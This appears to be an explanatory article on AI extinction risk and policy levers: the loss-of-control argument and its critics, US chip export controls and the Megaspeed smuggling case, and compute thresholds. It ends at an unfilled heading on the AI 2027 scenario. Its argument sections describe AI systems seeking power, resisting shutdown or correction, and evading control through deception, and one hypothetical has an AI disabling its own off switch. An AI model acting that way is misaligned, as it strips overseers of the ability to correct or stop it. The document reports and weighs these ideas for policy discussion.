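# Who can act on AI extinction risk: what policymakers, policy researchers and journalists can do

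## The extinction warning and who has power over AI development

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, mainly because people lose control of it. The usual argument concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody has a reliable way to set its goals. If its goals are wrong, its developers may be unable to stop it.

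Since 2023, governments as well as computer scientists have considered the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Legislators, officials, think tanks, campaign groups and reporters have tried to change how a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. How much they can achieve depends partly on how strong the argument is and partly on who controls the technology.

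### The claim and who makes it

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the best-known version of the extinction warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors at Chinese universities, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

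*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reaction to a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment means making an AI system's aims match the intended ones), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings a few days earlier, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

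Paul Christiano's change of mind is perhaps more telling, because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, are at the most pessimistic end of the range and give no percentage. Soares writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that if companies succeed in building superintelligence, everyone dies.

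The reasoning behind these statements is older than today's systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out roughly as follows. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Whatever final goal a system ends up with, some intermediate goals will help it get there, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. AI systems may also come to do the research that builds better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), so that their abilities grow faster than anyone can check them. When the developers notice a problem and try to shut the system down or correct it, it resists because it can't achieve its goal while switched off. If it is by then far better than people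 at planning and persuasion, it succeeds in stopping them.

Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate route to extinction, in which people misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. The debate over whether anyone should build superintelligence is mostly about loss of control.

### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, dispute the estimates of extinction risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examines how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers work from past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction or anything close to it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress or loss of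 control. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with training and a strong record in prediction) gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

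Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that track records cannot settle whom to believe, because a forecaster who exaggerates tail risks can look just as skilled as one who does not. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never reports anything below 1 percent, and so overstates every rare danger. The difference affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even there only slightly, so their average scores differ by about 0.0001 under the usual logarithmic scoring rule. Chance variation in the scores hides a gap that small until each has made something like a hundred million forecasts.

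Their conclusion for governments rests partly on legitimacy. They argue that a state that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not qualify. They reject restrictions on AI development and favor policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates and do no harm if the risk is negligible.

The medians are now four years old, but the argument about method does not depend on them. It seems to do the most damage to overly precise figures such as "more than 10 percent." It does much less to the 2023 statement, which contains no figure; Narayanan and Kapoor even praise the statement's bluntness while rejecting its substance. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sound policy should also work if the risk is high. MIRI's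 *Take Action* makes the same point with the example of an engineer who keeps traffic off a bridge when highly uncertain whether it will collapse. So the real disagreement is over whether the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or on those who would build AI, as MIRI does.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the reasoning itself, focusing on a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build them, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful too, and most people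 who want more of it do not rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument works only if some AI agents want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

Thorstad finds no examples or proofs that support a claim that strong. Developers have seen systems pursue the wrong goal. One that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. But these were simple systems, and a language model can explain why one should not give people tumours to speed up cancer research. In the best-known mathematical result, Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent moving between states that carry rewards. They proved that if one state opens up at least as many possible futures as another, then under most ways of shuffling the rewards the agent does at least as well there.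 An agent that is off has only one future, so most reward schemes favour staying on. Thorstad replies that if the "off" state were replaced with a large, closed network of harmless states, the same theorem would predict that most agents enter the network and stay. Developers also train an agent's values rather than picking them by shuffling, so the number of bad values it might have had is little evidence of the values it has.

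This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks mathematics has settled the matter, but it does not show that the danger is small. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours, and it declined. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish.

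A more political complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as misinformation and biased decisions, and serves AI companies' interests. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story the AI industry imposed. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that such talk increases hype and investment and found no evidence for it; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk, so their verdict is not neutral. Still, the companies' motives don't affect whether the extinction risk is real. Hinton also said in May 2023 that he had left Google so he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

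### Who controls what

AI companies have the most direct control over AI development. Their executives decide whether to start training a model, which tests to run, and whether and how to release the result. A company can later withdraw access that it sells over the internet, but it cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers set during training, once it has published them.

Every such decision depends on hardware that other firms supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Many of the data centres that run the chips belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Data centre operators can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can refuse service, but some of the largest also develop frontier models and would be policing themselves.

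Different governments have authority over these firms. The US government can regulate OpenAI and license the export of Nvidia's chips, but it needs the Dutch government's cooperation to regulate ASML and has no direct authority over a Chinese developer. This is why some campaigners want an international treaty.

How much leverage this chain of suppliers gives is disputed. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They said the techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They would rather invest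 in society's defences. Investing in defences suits misuse, where defenders can prepare for attackers who use AI as a tool, but it suits loss of control less well. People who fear the first superintelligence want to stop a few very large projects, and those do need enormous numbers of chips from very few factories.

Courts can overturn government decisions about AI. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech may cover part of AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, judge that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In their view, classifying AI research as secret would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom allow. They consider limits on publishing a model openly or selling access to it to be in a related category. People drafting bills therefore have a reason to regulate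 chips, weights or conduct rather than published ideas.

Voters choose only the legislators and some of the executives who have power over AI development. MIRI still counts on voters because, it argues, leaders respond to what their constituents demand.

### Formal power and the power to set the agenda

Policymakers (legislators, ministers, presidents, regulators and senior officials) hold formal power, which is the legal authority to forbid, license, buy or fund something. Agenda-setting power is influence over what gets discussed and which options are considered. Nobody has to obey the people who hold it, but they can affect legislation because legislators don't vote on problems they haven't heard of or remedies nobody has written down.

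The 2023 statement used only agenda-setting power and proposed no law. Its declared purpose was to "open up discussion" and to show experts who took the risk seriously how many others did too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, expressed hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can voice without seeming extreme.

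Journalists work mostly on the first half of the agenda. They decide which warnings reach a wide public and whom to quote for and against them, and they can uncover facts that a company would rather keep private. Policy researchers work mostly on the second half. They analyse problems and draft options at think tanks, universities, campaign groups or government institutes.

*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), by Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, draws on questionnaires answered by twelve decision-makers in North America and Europe, including a senator. The senator said that without outside groups it would be impossible to weigh the nuances of so many subjects. He checks what the groups tell him, asks them who disagrees, and discounts any group that has hidden a major objection. A policy researcher in the same study, whose job is to generate options, reported having minimal influence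 even in their own organisation. Twelve people are too few to generalise from, but these two answers show how a legislator can depend on policy researchers who feel they have little influence.

People also move between the groups. Christiano used to be head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In September 2026 he announced that he was moving to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

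### Six steps from persuasion to policy

Officials can be persuaded of the risk and still be unable to get a rule passed. Soares recalls dinners where people worried about AI raised the threat of terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he feared a far worse outcome, in which a self-improving AI wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares takes this as a sign that frank talk works, but he concedes that the officials in Washington who agree with him cannot solve the problem unless many more join them, in the United States and abroad.

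A hypothetical case shows the stages in between. A member of parliament reads a newspaper report about an AI system that disabled its own off switch during a test (*attention*). A think tank briefs her, and she comes to believe that such systems could one day kill everyone (*belief*). She says so in a speech (*public position*). With the think tank's help, she writes an amendment that would require a licence for any training run above a certain size (*drafted text*). Parliament passes it (*adopted rule*). Two years later, an inspector with the power to stop unlicensed runs finds one in a data centre and stops it (*enforcement*).

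Journalists and policy researchers can do a great deal in the first four steps. The fifth requires a majority or an executive's signature, and the sixth requires staff, money and access to the machines. Real cases are less orderly, since a government may adopt a rule for reasons unrelated to extinction, and a legislator may vote for one without believing in the danger. Each case below is placed at the furthest step it reached.

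## US export controls on AI chips

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a good or service abroad. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop companies selling the most powerful AI chips to China. Congress did not vote on this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already let the executive decide which goods with both civilian and military uses need a licence. The Act also exempted such rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. The department can act even faster by letter. Six weeks before the October rule came out, it told Nvidia by letter that its two best chips now needed a licence for China.

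US export controls on AI chips are probably the clearest case of a government limiting who can train large AI models. But officials imposed them for reasons other than extinction risk and have since reversed themselves several times.

### Why chips can be controlled

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical, and the best ones come from very few firms. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard of 2023, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips or more, and 100,000 of them need well over 100 megawatts. A smuggler can hide a few hundred servers, but a data centre of that size is hard to hide. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep replacing them.

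The US government can restrict sales of chips made abroad through its "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software, so TSMC has to comply.

### From supply-chain research to the 2022 rules

Much of the early analysis came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm, founded it in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on risks from advanced AI. In 2020 the CSET analysts Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained that a country cannot simply make do with older chips, because they use so much more electricity for the same work that training an advanced system on them is impractically expensive. Khan and other colleagues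 then examined which countries' firms could handle each stage of the supply chain. Chinese firms were especially weak in chipmaking equipment, where American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominated.

Khan and another analyst, Carrick Flynn, concluded from this that democracies should withhold chipmaking machines from China, so that it could not make advanced chips itself, but keep selling it most chips. China would then depend on imports that democracies could later deny to particular users. In June 2022, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET looked into who those users were by searching Chinese military purchasing records. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify.

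By then several of these people had joined the government. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology in January 2021, and Khan joined the council's staff. Matheny worked at the White House until mid-2022. The October rules went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed, restricting the chips as well as the machines used to make them.

It is hard to say how much the analysts changed the outcome, because the government was already moving this way. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology and pressed the Dutch government to withhold ASML's most advanced machines. CSET seems to have contributed a detailed analysis of where controls would work, and people who could turn it into regulations.

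Some of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI; Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such risks. But the Commerce Department justified the rules by saying that China used the chips to develop weapons and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, gave a broader reason in September 2022, saying that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

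### What counts as a controlled chip

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence if its arithmetic score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Exchange speed matters because training spreads the work over thousands of chips.

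The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering one. It slowed the connections on its chips to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing their computing speed, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers assembling the same power from many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the relevant limit of 2,400. The H20 was poor at training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was good at running finished models.

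| Nvidia chip | TPP score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Not open to case-by-case approval |

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The executive branch can both issue and repeal such rules on its own. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which extended licensing requirements for AI chips to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would get almost none. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or more under special arrangements. The rule also covered the weights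 of the most powerful unpublished models, identified by the amount of computing used to train them.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement without deciding what that would be, and formally withdrew most of the old rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

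Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose performance score is more than six times the H20's, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

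Some members of Congress wanted to limit this discretion. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got it removed from the annual defence bill in late 2025, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

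Reporters had been writing about chip smuggling for some time. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, described an inquiry into whether servers shipped from Singapore to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China. Later that year The New York Times investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes the allegation that Megaspeed let Chinese companies use the chips or sent them on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

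A letter that Senator Cotton's office posted in October 2025 repeated press reports of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and of a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's chip imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating, but Trump still approved H200 sales to China about two months after the letter.

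Megaspeed returned to the news in November 2026. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former head of the company, was a Chinese intelligence asset and had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang says he was unfaithful as Nvidia opens Megaspeed inquiry* (2026). China calls the spying allegation a smear, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, according to The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Return*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials gave the company assurances over the weekend before his return.

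Reuters then obtained records of 110 contract approvals inside Megaspeed. The contracts covered $13.3 billion of controlled Nvidia hardware, compared with $2 billion the year before. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes a $2.12 billion deposit from a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba for 615 computing systems. Reuters found nothing in the records about hardware reaching China or about who ultimately used the computing power.

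That gap in the evidence matters because there were two ways around the controls. One was to move the chips into China, which was illegal. The other was for a Chinese company to rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, which the rules did not fully cover until November 2026.

### The remote-access rule and the hearings

The Commerce Department announced a rule against such renting on 15 November 2026, about a week after the new allegations, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the press release from the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The release refers to "super intelligence" chips, but the danger it describes is other countries exploiting American technology, and it does not mention loss of control.

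Renting computing power sends no goods across a border, so officials attached the restriction to the hardware. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that pool their work count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to split a large customer between sites. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

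The scandal may have sped up the rule, but lawyers had expected parts of it anyway. By 12 November Chinese AI firms were rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity because they feared a similar rule, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). On 23 November the government put Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on a trade blacklist. Alibaba disputes the listing.

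House investigators questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. At the Senate hearing he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. A few days later, the House committees published a transcript that raises doubts about how hard Nvidia had looked for diversion. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told them that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had caused no concern when Nvidia vetted the company, according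 to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

The senators also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not come voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The hearing's most concrete result was the addition of three chip bills to the defence bill. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, was the last person who had to consent to them, and he did so on the day he questioned Huang, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where their chips are, which a treaty on AI might also need. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment such as ASML's. By 9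 December all three were in the House's final text of the defence bill, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days. If the bill becomes law, a president could not drop these controls by changing a regulation.

Nvidia, which had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, was now losing on a stricter measure. The 2025 investigation had already included most of the important information about the chips, but the alleged spy and the affair got far more attention. Congress could respond within weeks because legislators had been working on the three bills for months. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

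The controls have reached enforcement, the last of the six steps, but it came late and caught only part of the trade. In December prosecutors charged the head of a Chinese electronics company who had worked with Megaspeed with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Even Chinese universities on the US blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026).

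### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, told an interviewer in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their latest model had less world knowledge than the best American ones because they had used less computing to train it. A company that is behind has some reason to blame its chips, but Chinese firms' spending is stronger evidence of a shortage. Alibaba's subsidiary would probably not have spent billions of dollars on Nvidia systems in Southeast Asia if chips made in China had been as good and as plentiful.

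Yet the delay looks short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a model called R1. It had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on only 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rules. (Those chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting as many abroad today would require a licence.)

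Neither kind of evidence shows how much difference the controls made, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. Followers can also copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, which keeps the gap between the best models small even when the gap in chips is large. The chip shortage probably has more effect on how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. Chinese developers also got around the controls throughout, so a short delay is weak evidence of what strict enforcement would do. The controls seem to have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but there is little sign so far that they have given US developers a lead of years.

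### Time for safety, or a faster race

The effect of export controls on extinction risk depends partly on how the leading country uses its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also benefits from the controls. The opposing view is that the controls convince the US and Chinese governments that they are in a contest they must not lose, which makes each less willing to slow down.

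A simple model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, allows for both effects. Two teams are building a powerful AI, and each knows how capable the other is. Each chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which both teams value at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

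Suppose one team leads by *d* and takes a level of care *s*, and enmity between the teams is *e*. The team behind can overtake only by taking less care than *s* − *d*, so trying to win is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team behind therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so this is the most care the leader can take without giving it a reason to try. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If export controls widen the lead to 0.45, the chance falls to 10 percent. But if they also raise enmity to 0.9, it rises to 50 percent, which is worse than with no controls.

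Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, but there is evidence about the direction of each. On enmity, Scott told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed that America must win. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for limits on AI development, but she treated this as a separate question from keeping American technology away from the Chinese military.

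China has also been spending more on its own chips, including through a state fund of about $47 billion set up in 2024. If that spending succeeds, the controls will have helped remove much of the leverage they gave the US. But they aren't the only cause, because China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips since well before 2022, and when the US allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip.

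Another problem with the case for buying time is that the lead that matters in the model is over the nearest rival. For an American company, that rival is usually another American company, which export controls don't hold back. An American developer that slowed down to make its system safer would fall behind its domestic competitors long before a Chinese one caught up. The controls would buy time for safety only if something else made the American companies slow down together, and neither the export rules nor the three chip bills would do that.

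## Compute thresholds and the AI 2027 scenario: how researchers' ideas reached governments

A law about frontier models has to specify which models it covers, in terms that a company can apply before training and an inspector can check afterwards. "The most capable models" is too vague, because even the developer doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. In 2023 policy researchers proposed a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic adopted a version of it within months. In April 2025 another group of researchers published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI kills everyone in 2030. The US vice president read it, but its effects are much harder to identify.

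### Training compute as a legal definition

Compute thresholds are based on a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it in advance because they have to book the chips, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Training compute is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more.

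The standard estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

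6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is about this size. Training it would take 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips a little over two months at 40 percent of their top speed. The computation required is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the threshold of 10^26 that the United States used in 2023. The model could therefore be subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI even if its developer didn't have to report anything about it to the US government.

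### From a research paper to an order and a law

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, published *Frontier AI Regulation* with more than twenty co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards and reporting requirements for frontier models, and they discussed licensing as a way to enforce the standards. They suggested that a simple legal definition could cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. A few months earlier Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, had described how chips could save occasional snapshots of the weights they were training, which inspectors might use to check that developers kept to such a limit.

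In *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, proposed a much stricter use of compute thresholds: a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of ChatGPT. Only a new international consortium would be allowed to exceed that limit. Companies above a second, lower threshold would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. Governments adopted the idea of a threshold but used it to decide who has to report and test.

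President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the features that could make a model dangerous.

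The order used the same number as the July paper, 10^26. This suggests that the paper influenced the order but does not prove it, since 10^26 was also a convenient round number just above the training compute of every model known at the time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable model, had used about 2 × 10^25. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped with the order's reporting requirements. RAND's president by then was Jason Matheny, who had founded the centre behind much of the early research on chip controls. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

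The Commerce Department started collecting information from companies in early 2024 and proposed a regulation for quarterly reports that September, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model trained with more than 10^26 operations. State laws in California and New York use the same threshold.

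Europe's threshold is part of a statute, which is much harder to revoke than an executive order. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden's order. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. At the time that probably covered only GPT-4 and Google's newly announced Gemini Ultra. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble includes difficulty controlling a model among the risks. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that neglect them.

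### Do efficiency gains make thresholds obsolete?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model two years later with an eighth of the compute, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work.

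DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Turning V3 into R1 took fairly little further training. R1 also shows a second weakness, because some of its ability comes from "thinking" at length before it answers, which training compute does not measure.

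Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024, but only as a first filter. A regulator would use compute to choose which few models to examine, then decide from the examination what the developer must do. The EU's rules work partly in this way. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it seems just as capable, a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

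Another reply is that the leading companies benefit from efficiency gains too, and they usually spend as much as before or more to get a better model. A new dangerous ability should therefore tend to appear first in a very large training run, above the threshold, and reach smaller developers later. This is reassuring if the worry is that the first superintelligence escapes control, since the threshold needs to cover only that system. It is less reassuring about misuse by many people, because the threshold will miss the cheaper models with the same ability that appear a year or two later.

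Improving methods are a bigger problem for a permanent ban such as Miotti's than for a reporting rule. The ban is meant to keep certain abilities from existing, so its compute cap would have to fall as methods improved. If the compute needed for the same abilities halves every eight months, the cap of 10^24 would need to be about 23 times lower after three years, and it would start to cover many more ordinary projects.

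### What the AI 2027 scenario describes

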